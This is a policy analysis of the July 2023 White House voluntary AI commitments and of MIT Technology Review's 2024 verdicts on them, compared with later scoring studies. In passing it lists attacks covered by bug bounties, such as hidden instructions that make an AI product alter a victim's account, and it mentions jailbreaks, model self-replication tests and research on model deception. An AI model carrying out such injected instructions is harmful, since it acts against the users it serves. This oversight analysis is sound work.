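# MIT Technology Review's July 2024 review of the White House AI commitments

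## What the companies promised in July 2023 and how the review checked it

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House on how they would test their AI systems, secure them and inform the public about them. A year later Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, asked the companies what they had done to keep these commitments, and outside experts looked at the answers. In *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago*, Heikkilä (2024) gave two commitments the verdict "Very good", three "Good" and three "More work is needed".

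The seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tim Fist noted in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, that these included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build the most capable AI of the time. The pledges carried no penalties. The Biden administration presented them as a first step while it drafted an executive order on AI and pressed Congress for legislation.

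### The eight pledges

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* gives the full wording of the commitments in three pages. Two of its terms need explaining. Red-teaming means having people deliberately probe an AI system for flaws and dangerous abilities. President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Federal Register (2023) printed that November, defines it more formally as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. They are stored in a file of billions or trillions of entries, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

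In the order and numbering of the White House text, the companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, with help from independent experts, for every major public release. The testing has to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to hacking, to what a system can do once it has tools or controls physical equipment, to whether a model can copy itself ("self-replicate"), and to bias and discrimination.
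2. Share information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The concrete duty is to set up or join a forum that develops common safety standards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Only staff whose job requires it may have access, the weights must sit in a secure environment, and each company must run an insider threat detection programme, meaning a system for catching employees who might steal or leak them.
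4. Reward outsiders who find problems. A company can offer bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour by a model, or it can add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting software flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark (a signal embedded in the content that is hard to remove), with provenance data (a record of where the content came from), or with both. The companies also promised tools that let people check whether a given piece of content came from the company's own system.
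6. Publish a report on every significant new model. It should cover the model's abilities and limits, its appropriate and inappropriate uses, the safety evaluations, the effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial tests that the company ran to decide whether the model was fit to deploy. Developers often publish such material as a "model card".
7. Give priority to research on the harms AI can do to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This pledge also covers empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product) and protecting children.
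8. Build advanced AI that helps with problems like climate change, cancer and cyber threats, support the training of students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Whether a company's bug bounty programme includes AI systems is a yes-or-no question. The seventh pledge is among the hardest to check, because the companies "commit generally" to a list of good causes. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the pledges contain no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough. Their example is child protection, where blocking the generation of child abuse images and monitoring how young children use a chatbot would both count, though they have little in common.

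The information-sharing pledge is also weaker than it looks. The companies "commit to establish or join" a forum, but the forum is described only as something that "can" facilitate the exchange of information about new risks. Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. On a literal reading, this went most of the way to meeting the concrete part of the pledge before the members had exchanged any information.

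A more serious gap is that the pledges do not say how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. The pledges do not require a company to brief its senior managers on the results before they decide, or to let outside experts test the final version instead of an earlier one that may still change. A company could therefore find a dangerous ability, release the model anyway, publish the finding and still keep its pledges on testing and reporting.

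### How long the pledges last, and which models they cover

Two clauses ahead of the numbered list do a lot to settle what counts as keeping a pledge.

The companies "intend" the pledges to stay in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause gives no date and doesn't specify whose regulations would count (a federal law, a state law, the European Union's), how much overlap is "substantial", or who decides when the condition has been met. The review treated all eight pledges as still in effect, which was possible in July 2024.

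The other clause, on scope, is much more restrictive. Where the pledges mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House text lists the models that marked this frontier: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Within days, Fist pointed out in the CNAS commentary that the pledges did not cover systems only as capable as GPT-4 or less so, and probably did not cover specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth.

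The pledges on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports refer to models or systems "within scope", but those on information sharing, societal research and society's great challenges do not. So the scope clause mostly narrows the pledges whose duties are easiest to check.

In September 2023 eight more companies signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It keeps the expiry clause but changes the scope to cover any model that outperforms the signing company's own best model to date. This is a far wider duty for a company behind the leaders, because its next flagship model is covered even if a competitor has a better one.

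Inflection's own products show the difference. In November 2023 the company announced a new language model in Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023). By its account the model was substantially more capable than its predecessor, Inflection-1, and the second most capable language model in the world. It beat PaLM 2 on most standard benchmarks and Claude 2 on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. It did not beat GPT-4. Here is how the two texts treat it:

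| | Model to beat | Is Inflection-2 covered? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 text | The best on the market (GPT-4) | No |
| September 2023 text | The company's own best (Inflection-1) | Yes |

The July wording that Inflection signed did not require it to red-team Inflection-2, report on it or include it in a bounty programme. The Inflection-2 announcement does describe rigorous safety evaluation, and it mentions that Inflection was the first company to sign the pledges. The September text contains no statement that it replaces the July text for the first seven signatories, so it is unclear whether the wider scope ever bound them.

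The revision also loosened some commitments by adding that red-teaming and information sharing should be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations, and that testers should look at the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Neither version explains how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. Both also leave out the smaller, cheaper models that companies release alongside their flagships, even though many people may use them.

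The review covers only the first seven signatories, whose July 2023 commitments on testing and documentation did not apply to models weaker than GPT-4. Testing and documenting such a model went beyond the pledge, so a company that did neither had not broken it. A general verdict on "red-teaming" doesn't separate these models from the ones the pledge covered.

### How Heikkilä arrived at the verdicts

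Heikkilä wrote to all seven companies and asked for details of what they had done on each pledge. Six answered, and Inflection declined. Asking directly made sense because, as Wang and colleagues note, only the sixth pledge commits the companies to public reporting, so a company could be keeping several others without any public evidence of it. But the evidence Heikkilä gathered was largely what each company chose to tell a reporter, and an outsider has almost no means of checking such answers on a subject like insider threats.

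Two experts read the replies. Merve Hickok lectures at the University of Michigan School of Information and works on AI, democracy and social justice. Rishi Bommasani is a Stanford researcher who studies how transparent AI companies are about their models. He later co-authored the study by Wang and colleagues, which scored a larger group of signatories on the same pledges. Brandie Nonnecke, then director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, also commented on the companies' progress.

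Nonnecke had already taken a fairly hopeful public position in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), which argued that the pledges might be the strongest step available in a country where legislation tends to stall. The testing and reporting would produce documents that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could use as evidence against deceptive or unfair practices. Voluntary disclosure would also avoid the free-speech challenges that a legal duty to publish might face. But she also warned that the companies had strong financial reasons to produce evaluations and reports that put their systems in a good light. She had told Tech Brew (2023) that July that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". The same worry applies to the July 2024 review, because it relied on the companies' own replies.

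Five of the eight verdicts were "Good" or better, but Hickok's overall judgement was harsher than that tally might suggest. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI* quotes her as seeing "some good practices towards their own products" but nothing close to what good governance or the protection of rights would take. The two assessments are compatible if the grades measure activity on each pledge and Hickok was judging how much was still needed for an adequate system of safeguards, which seems the most natural reading of her remark.

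The review published no criteria for its grades, so what they measure is partly guesswork. Readers cannot tell how much activity separates "Good" from "Very good", or whether a company's silence counted against the group. The scale also has no failing grade, so "More work is needed" could describe a pledge that most companies had half kept or one that most had ignored.

The review also gives each pledge one grade for the whole group, so it does not rank the companies, and a strong performance by two or three of them could raise the grade for the rest. Most of the usable information is in the text accompanying each verdict, which names individual companies and what they reported. MIT Technology Review later updated the article with information from Meta, so the current version differs somewhat from the July 2024 version.

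### The summaries above each verdict

Above each verdict, the review prints a short statement of the pledge. These statements match, word for word, the summaries in the press fact sheet that the White House issued the same day as the three-page text, and don't come from the text itself. The fact sheet is preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI governance documents. Small differences in wording rule out the later fact sheet for the second group of signatories, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), as the source. For example, the July sheet and the review both refer to the "insidiousness and prevalence" of AI's dangers to society, while the later sheet has "potential magnitude and prevalence".

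The summaries leave out the scope clause, the expiry clause and most of the specific duties, though using them is understandable in a magazine article because they are short and readable. The summary on testing omits self-replication. The summary on outside reporting omits bounties and promises only "facilitating" the discovery of flaws, which a company could arguably do by providing an email address for reports. The summaries also leave out tools for detecting a company's own AI content, publishing adversarial test results, limiting staff access to weights, and protecting children.

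In other places the summaries are broader than the full text. In the AGORA copy, the companies commit to ensuring that users know when "content" is AI-generated. The full text covers only audio and visual content, a difference that Ee and O'Brien noticed at the time. It also exempts material that is easy to tell from reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. Work on watermarking text therefore fits the promise as the review prints it, but the companies did not commit to such work in the full text.

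The fact sheet also contains a sentence on releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which has no direct counterpart in the full text. Paul Scharre of CNAS called that line "a gaping hole" because it lets a company publish a model's weights whenever it intends to, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Meta had released its Llama 2 models that week, and an uncensored version of one was online within a day.

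## The eight verdicts and the companies' answers

The review grouped the six companies' answers under eight headings, one for each pledge, and ended each section with a verdict and a short reason for it. The answers date from 2024, and some no longer describe what the companies do.

| Pledge | Verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Good | Independent researchers need broader access to the models |
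| 2. Information sharing | More work is needed | Some of the effort may be window dressing |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Good | Little agreement on the best way to do it |
| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | More work is needed | Bug bounties are far from comprehensive |
| 5. Marking AI content | Good | Watermarks are still experimental and unreliable |
| 6. Public reporting | More work is needed | Too little on data, training, incidents and energy use |
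| 7. Research on societal risks | Very good | An easy pledge for rich companies to keep |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Very good | None, beyond a remark that AI has yet to prevent cancer |

### Testing, information sharing and security

All six companies told Heikkilä that both their own staff and outsiders probed their models for flaws. Anthropic gave the most specific example. It let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* adds that the institute tested a near-final version and shared its results with its American counterpart. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, made an "initial exploration" of the model's autonomy. Anthropic's internal rules did not require a full round of safety tests for this model, but the company tested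 it anyway, citing its White House pledge as one reason. But Anthropic later refused the institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Bommasani objected that companies mostly described what they had done. Amazon and Anthropic, for example, said they had worked with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, but Bommasani wanted to see how much such work reduced the risk to children.

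One of Microsoft's answers comes fairly close to meeting this objection. The company had asked NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists who rate news sources, to test its image generator, Designer. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gives the results. NewsGuard wrote prompts asking for pictures that supported well-known false stories about politics, international affairs and elections, and 12% of the 275 resulting images were problematic. Microsoft then improved its filters, tested again and found 3.6%. If both percentages refer to the full set, the number of problematic images fell from about 33 to about 10. This effect was measured, but it is limited because Microsoft ran the second test itself and reused prompts it had already seen fail, and a filter can improve on known prompts without improving much on new ones.

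The same report makes the "Good" for testing look somewhat generous. External testing is half of what the first pledge promises. In May 2024, ten months after signing, Microsoft, one of the largest signatories, was still "building external red teaming capacity" so that third parties could test its highly capable models before release. This isn't necessarily a breach, since many of Microsoft's AI products ran on models from OpenAI, which did its own red-teaming.

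Anthropic chose to give the UK institute and METR access for testing, but Hickok wanted independent researchers in general to have broader access. That would let them look for problems that neither the company nor its chosen partners had thought of.

The companies' main answer on information sharing was the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined by the time of the review. Bommasani doubted that working with nonprofits the companies fund themselves was in the spirit of the pledge. Many of the companies also belonged to an AI safety consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members also include universities and civil society groups, so it better addresses Bommasani's concern. Microsoft reported that by May 2024 the consortium had launched five working groups to contribute guidance, datasets and test environments.

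Membership shows only that a channel for sharing information exists. According to the review, it was unclear how much of the advertised effort would lead to meaningful change. The best example of information reaching governments is probably under the testing pledge, where British officials shared their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with American officials.

The companies' answers on protecting model weights were more technical. Microsoft said it encrypted them. In its transparency report, it specifies encryption "at rest", which protects the stored file, and "in transit", which protects the file as it moves between machines. Neither stops an employee who has permission to load the model. The pledge's rules on insiders are meant for that case, and Microsoft describes strict access controls and monitoring for internal and external threats wherever it deploys highly capable models. Anthropic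 said that independent assessors checked its controls. OpenAI listed six measures it was still developing, including cryptographic protection built into AI hardware.

MIT Technology Review rated the group "Good" because all six companies reported extra precautions, but noted that they did not seem to agree on the best way to protect a model. Without an agreed standard, "Good" can only mean that each company was doing something sensible by its own account. The rating doesn't show whether a skilled thief or a foreign intelligence service could have taken the weights.

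### Bug bounties, watermarks and model cards

Five of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) reported a bug bounty programme that covered AI systems. Amazon had a web form for reporting vulnerabilities. The verdict on this pledge was still "More work is needed", which the programmes' rules partly explain.

Google extended its existing programme to AI in October 2023, and Google (2023) presented the change as a way of carrying out the White House pledges. The company pays for attacks such as these:

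- hidden instructions that make an AI product change something in a victim's account without the victim noticing
- extracting sensitive, non-public information from a model's training data
- stealing the exact weights of a confidential model

Google's bug bounty program does not pay users for getting a product to produce forbidden or false content in their own sessions. That excludes most "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to break its safety rules. Google directs those reports to a separate channel.

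OpenAI's programme had a similar exclusion. It offered between $200 and $20,000 per finding, but not for "model safety issues", because, in a passage of the rules quoted by TechTarget, these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This reasoning has some merit, since a programmer can repair a faulty login page in an afternoon, whereas a model that explains how to make a weapon may need new training. Still, someone who found a dangerous behaviour in ChatGPT could report it but not earn a bounty for it.

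The White House text mentions unsafe behaviour but does not specify which flaws an existing bounty programme has to cover once it includes AI. Google and OpenAI could therefore leave out most unsafe behaviour and still keep the pledge as written. OpenAI's programme was also older than the pledge: OpenAI (2023) announced it on 11 April, three months before the White House event. (A separate bounty for safety and abuse problems, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March 2026, still excludes general jailbreaks.)

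The review instead objected that bounties were nowhere near comprehensive enough. It said it would have been good to see examples of successful audits, in which an outside party examines a whole system, since laws such as the EU's AI Act were going to require them. Nonnecke expected that learning to do audits well would take years, because the standards have to cover a system's effects on society as well as its technical workings. She also worried that the first companies to commission audits could set a poor precedent by examining some risks and overlooking others. These concerns are reasonable, but the fourth pledge does not mention audits, so the companies received the lowest verdict partly for lacking something they had not promised.

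Several of the companies had tools for marking AI-generated content. Google had SynthID, which hides a watermark in images, audio, video and text. Amazon put an invisible watermark in every image from its Titan generator, and Meta had built watermarking tools for images and speech. Anthropic said it had none because Claude did not generate images.

Several companies also used the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, the software that makes an image attaches a record of when and how it was made. The record is cryptographically signed, so changes to it can be detected. By the end of 2023, Microsoft was automatically attaching these records to images from Designer, Paint and the version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 that it sells to businesses. It also ran a website where people could upload a file and check for a record, the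 kind of detection tool the companies had pledged to develop.

A record stored alongside an image can become separated from it. Microsoft concedes that neither such records nor watermarks are enough alone, and recommends combining them with other methods. The review took a similar view of the technology and gave a "Good" because watermarking, though unreliable, was better than nothing in a busy election year. Companies naturally prefer technical remedies, but Bommasani was unsure whether this one addressed the social problems that make people want to know where an image came from. For example, a watermark can show that a humiliating picture of a classmate is fake, but the classmate still has to live with the picture.

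The review counts Amazon among the members of C2PA in July 2024, which needs a correction or at least a footnote. C2PA (2024) announced on 12 September that Amazon had joined as a new steering committee member and would begin attaching the records to Titan images. Amazon may have held a lower level of membership before then, but the announcement implies that its images did not yet carry the records in July. This doesn't affect whether Amazon kept the pledge, which a watermark alone satisfies. Meta, which the review correctly listed as a non-member, joined a week before Amazon's announcement, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024).

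On public reporting, nearly every company pointed to its model cards. The review observed that the pledge is so open to interpretation that companies can meet it with very different amounts of disclosure. The addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fair example. Anthropic gives detailed scores for coding, mathematics and reading charts, and reports that the model correctly refused 96.4% of a set of toxic requests and wrongly refused 11% of a set of harmless ones. For the more serious tests, on weapons, hacking and autonomy, the company describes the kinds of test it ran and says the model stayed below its "thresholds of concern", but it doesn't disclose the scores, the thresholds or the UK institute's findings.

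The pledge permits some of this, because companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible. An exact score on a bioweapons test might help someone who intends harm. But without the score, outsiders have to trust the conclusion and cannot judge whether a model passed easily or barely.

Hickok wanted companies to go further and disclose where their training data came from, how they trained their models, what safety incidents they had, how much energy they used, how they were governed and what financial ties they had to one another. The sixth pledge covers hardly any of this, so her criticism, like the criticism about audits, applies at least as much to the pledge as to the companies.

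### The two "Very good" verdicts

The companies listed many projects under the seventh pledge, on research into societal risks. Anthropic reported studies of deception, discrimination and persuasion by its models. Google had put money into a safety research fund run through the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft listed $20 million in compute credits, meaning free use of its data centres, for such research. The credits were provided through the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that gives academics access to computing power.

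Microsoft's announcement, *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), confirms the $20 million credit but describes the pilot as serving AI research in general, including work on health care, infrastructure, education and the environment as well as safety and privacy. The share that went to research on societal risks is unknown, so $20 million is an upper limit. Microsoft also counted 24 research fellows working on AI and society, whose posts it describes as one-year collaborations with its own researchers.

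The review gave this pledge the top verdict, though it called it easy to meet for some of the world's richest AI laboratories. It added that, according to critics, AI safety research draws attention and money away from more immediate harms such as discrimination and bias. This criticism is a bigger problem for the verdict than the review acknowledged, because the pledge's own headline includes avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination". If the critics are right, the companies did a great deal of research but too little of the kind they had promised first. Settling the matter would require knowing how each company divided its research budget, which the review does not report.

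The eighth pledge was to use AI to address society's greatest challenges, and the companies could present finished work. Google DeepMind had AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Microsoft had used satellite images and AI to help the response to the Maui wildfires. Pfizer had used Claude to look for trends in cancer research. MIT Technology Review found some of this work exciting.

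It is weaker evidence that the companies kept a pledge, partly because a pledge this broad is nearly impossible for a large technology company to break. The pledge also concerns "frontier AI systems", while AlphaFold 3 and GraphCast are specialised scientific tools, quite different from the general-purpose models that the rest of the text is about. A protein model does not help fulfil the pledge's promises on training and public understanding, and the review's explanation of its verdict mentions only science and weather forecasting.

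### Reading the verdicts together

MIT Technology Review did not declare any pledge broken. It gave its two best verdicts to a pledge it called easy and one it judged by showcase projects. It gave its three lowest to the pledges on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting, which would let outsiders see more of what the companies do or check it themselves.

The reviewers were stricter with some pledges than with others. They faulted the companies on disclosure for falling short of good practice, but credited them on research for the amount they had done. Judged only on its wording, the fourth pledge would come out near the top, with five of the six companies running the programme it asks for. The seventh, judged on bias and privacy specifically, might come out lower. The verdicts alone therefore don't establish that the companies were glad to do research and build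 tools but reluctant to be examined, though there is probably some truth in that.

Bommasani also said it was unclear what the pledges had changed and whether the companies would have taken the same steps anyway, a doubt that applies to all eight verdicts. The companies' documents contain evidence for both possibilities. OpenAI's bug bounty predated the pledges, and Microsoft had had an AI red team since 2018, had co-founded C2PA in 2021 and had announced its plan to label AI images in May 2023, two months before the White House event. But Google tied its expanded bounty programme to the pledges, as Anthropic did its testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Microsoft its plans for external red-teaming. Companies have an obvious interest in presenting planned work as a promise kept, so these statements do not prove that the pledges influenced them. They do suggest that the pledges gave people inside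 the companies something to cite.

White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson thanked the companies for their progress and repeated the president's call for Congress to pass bipartisan legislation on AI. Nonnecke thought that without such legislation the best the US could do was to demand that companies follow through on their commitments. But she repeated her warning from 2023 that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated", a remark that CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation* reprints. Google and OpenAI, for example, each decided which flaws would count under their bounty rules.

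The review ended by calling it odd, a year on, that the pledges focused on hypothetical dangers such as bioweapons and did not mention consumer protection, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, data and copyright, or the environmental footprint of AI models. The last two overlap with Hickok's complaints about undisclosed training data and energy use. The companies did not have to answer for any of these omissions in the review because they had promised nothing about them. In a newsletter about the review, Heikkilä pointed out that the companies could opt out even of the promises they had made.

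## How the verdicts compare with other assessments of the same pledges

Most of the other journalists and researchers who assessed the White House pledges between 2023 and 2025 relied, as Heikkilä did, on what the companies chose to tell them. The main exception is Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 signatories using the companies' public documents. They write that their findings "largely agree" with the review, but their scores for individual pledges often differ from its verdicts.

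### Assessments based on the companies' own accounts

Kevin Roose of The New York Times assessed the pledges in July 2023, within days of the White House event. The companies had not yet had time to keep or break them, so he could judge only what they had promised. Wang and colleagues also report broad agreement with Roose, but that agreement can hardly cover what the companies did afterwards.

Transformer published a harsher assessment, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, in July 2024, the same month as the review. It drew on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed AI companies' safety efforts for the website AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded flaws in its models, although the pledge mentions such flaws, and that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves.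 Meta replied that it did not test specifically for self-replication but did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor.

Meta concedes the omission in its reply. Hacking skill might help a model copy itself onto other people's machines, but a model with access to its own weights and a rented server might not need it. Meta and Microsoft also signed the July 2023 text, which lacks the qualifier "where relevant" from the White House's September version. But the July text covers only models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals, and it is doubtful that either company had released one of its own by then. The finding is therefore good evidence of a gap in testing but weaker evidence of a broken pledge.

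Stein-Perlman accepted that most companies were technically meeting most of the pledges, though often weakly. For example, the bounty programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta formally complied but excluded jailbreaks and cases where a model helps with misuse.

Stein-Perlman's site also kept a public list of AI companies' promises, separate from its scorecard. In a post announcing the list, AI Lab Watch argued that companies should show they are doing what they have announced. The post also named useful commitments that no company had made, including "anything concrete on using external auditors". MIT Technology Review had nevertheless faulted the companies for a lack of audits.

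In November 2024, Miller repeated much of Heikkilä's exercise for the news service MLex in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024). The same six companies gave details, while Inflection's chief executive sent only a general statement. None of the updates contained the word "audit". Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, told a Washington event that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system. The review had given that pledge its lowest verdict. The two judgements can both be right, because Buchanan was satisfied that the documents existed and showed test results, whereas Hickok wanted to know what they left out.

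In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon, Google and other signatories for written statements on the White House pledges and on a separate accord about AI and elections, which companies had signed in Munich that February. The resulting brief, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), graded only the election accord and accepted the companies' claims without checking them. Its grades therefore cannot confirm or contradict the review's verdicts.

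The Brennan Center had asked about each numbered pledge. Answering for Amazon, Schrantz (2025) described how the company encrypts customers' data but did not mention protecting its own model weights. Google did address the weights, writing in the same published correspondence that it develops and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. Neither company described a programme for detecting insider threats, which the third pledge specifically requires.

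### How the 16-company study worked

Wang and colleagues divided the text of the eight pledges into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a passage of the original wording. Each pledge has between two and seven indicators. The pledge on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has an insider threat programme, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. With 16 companies, this produced 480 scores.

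A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the passage required. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with the AI search service Perplexity. Two of them scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four researchers then settled the rest by discussion.

The paper calls this rate "substantial agreement", which seems a little generous. Slightly more than half of the final scores are passes, so two people guessing in the same proportions would agree about half the time. The actual rate is roughly halfway between that and perfect agreement, on questions designed to be easy to decide. The paper names the pledges' ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements.

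The average score was 53%. (The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper gives 54% in the conference proceedings and 52% on the proceedings' website.) OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight companies that signed in September 2023.

Inflection, which declined to answer Heikkilä, scored 36.7%. The other six of the first seven companies to sign averaged 74.4% and had the six highest scores in the study. Heikkilä therefore heard only from the companies with the best public records, so the review's group verdicts may be too favorable to the seven as a whole.

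The study's choice of models works against the early signatories. Where a question concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024. This suits the September 2023 text better than the narrower July version that the first seven companies had signed. Microsoft's flagship in the study was Phi-4, a small language model, and the company lost a point because its Phi-4 report included no safety results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The July text probably did not require Microsoft to report on that model.

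### Model weights: "Good" or 17%?

The verdicts appear to differ most on the protection of model weights. The review rated this pledge "Good". Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for it in their abstract, the lowest of any pledge, with 11 companies at zero, but their results section gives 22.9%.

The company scores explain the discrepancy. Each of the 16 companies was scored on three questions, for 48 possible points. Amazon and Google earned one point each, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, for a total of 8, or 16.7%. The score tables also give Palantir, a data-analysis company, three automatic points because, as far as the authors know, it doesn't develop frontier models. That raises the total to 11, or 22.9%. The abstract's figure counts Palantir as zero, and the paper lists it among the 11 companies with no points. Leaving Palantir out would be more sensible,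 and gives 8 points out of 45, or 17.8%.

The review covered only the first seven signatories, so their scores are the fairer comparison:

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited staff access | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Inflection | No | No | No | 0 |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0 |
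| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |

The seven original signatories together earned 8 of 21 points, or 38.1%. Without Inflection, the figure is 44.4%. Much of the gap between "Good" and 17% therefore comes from the nine later signatories, whose only points came from Palantir's automatic pass. But 38% is low for a group that MIT Technology Review rated "Good".

The rest of the gap comes mainly from how each assessment treated a lack of public evidence. A "No" in the table means the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so a company with excellent security and no published description of it would score zero. A published description could also be insufficient. Anthropic described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that it used them to restrict access to weights, so it lost that point. Meta had stated its intention to detect insider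 threats but had not shown that it had done so. Heikkilä had direct replies from the companies, and the review gave credit for the precautions they reported.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security measures private. But they argue that other companies could probably reveal more without much risk, because at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures. This is persuasive for insider threat programmes, which only Anthropic disclosed, because a thief learns very little from hearing that one exists.

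A company can lose credit in the study for keeping good security private, and it could get credit in the review for precautions that exist mostly on paper. Tim Fist anticipated this problem in the CNAS commentary. He wanted companies to have ways to prove that they had kept the pledges. He warned that, especially in security, there is "a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

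### The other pledges

The table below compares the review's verdicts with average scores from the study. The averages for the first seven companies were recalculated from the company scores. The 16-company average for model weights includes Palantir's automatic points.

| Pledge | Verdict | All 16 | First seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Good | 35% | 57% |
| 2. Information sharing | More work is needed | 53% | 75% |
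| 3. Protecting model weights | Good | 23% | 38% |
| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | More work is needed | 34% | 71% |
| 5. Marking AI content | Good | 92% | 100% |
| 6. Public reporting | More work is needed | 64% | 76% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Very good | 55% | 71% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Very good | 35% | 43% |

For the first seven companies, the three pledges that the review rated lowest scored between 71% and 76% in the study, while the two it rated "Very good" scored 71% and 43%. If the study and the review were measuring the same thing, the pledges with better verdicts should generally have scored higher.

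The fifth pledge's overall score is high partly because half of the 16 companies, including Anthropic and Inflection, did not make models that generate audio or images and so passed automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, still a strong result. The Brennan Center handled this better in its work on the election accord, marking a commitment "not applicable" if it had nothing to do with a company's products.

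The study is stricter than the pledge on outside reporting. It has separate criteria for new and extended bounty programmes, although the pledge requires only one of them. Google and Meta extended existing programmes, so they received only 50%. Inflection also received 50%, because it had started a small programme but had no older one to extend. If either option is enough, all of the first seven signatories pass, as does Adobe among the later ones.

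OpenAI's full marks on this pledge are also doubtful. Wang and colleagues credited the company with extending its bounty programme to "model issues", but the programme's public 2023 rules, which TechTarget quoted, excluded model safety issues. Stein-Perlman treated the same exclusion as a failure to meet the commitment.

The scores for information sharing and public reporting are high partly because some of the questions are easy. Every company passed the question about joining a forum, because all 16 belonged to the US government's AI safety consortium. Every company also reported its models' abilities, which it has commercial reasons to do anyway. The question about sharing information with governments was much harder to pass, because the researchers required public evidence that a company had shared non-public information. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed this question, because they had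 agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The study supports only part of the "Very good" verdict on research into societal risks. Six of the first seven companies earned the point for AI safety research, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Miller reported that David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI and election interference at Meta, told a Senate committee that his former teams no longer existed. Heikkilä's review concentrated on studies and funding and did not discuss the part of the pledge about trust and safety teams.

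The assessments disagree most clearly on the pledge about society's greatest challenges. Heikkilä's examples included Pfizer's use of Claude in cancer research. Wang and colleagues did not count commercial services as support for research, so they gave Amazon no point for helping businesses develop drugs. Anthropic scored zero on the whole pledge. No company passed the question on helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI received no point for it because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and not its limitations or impact. This is a very literal reading of a pledge that asks only for support of such initiatives.

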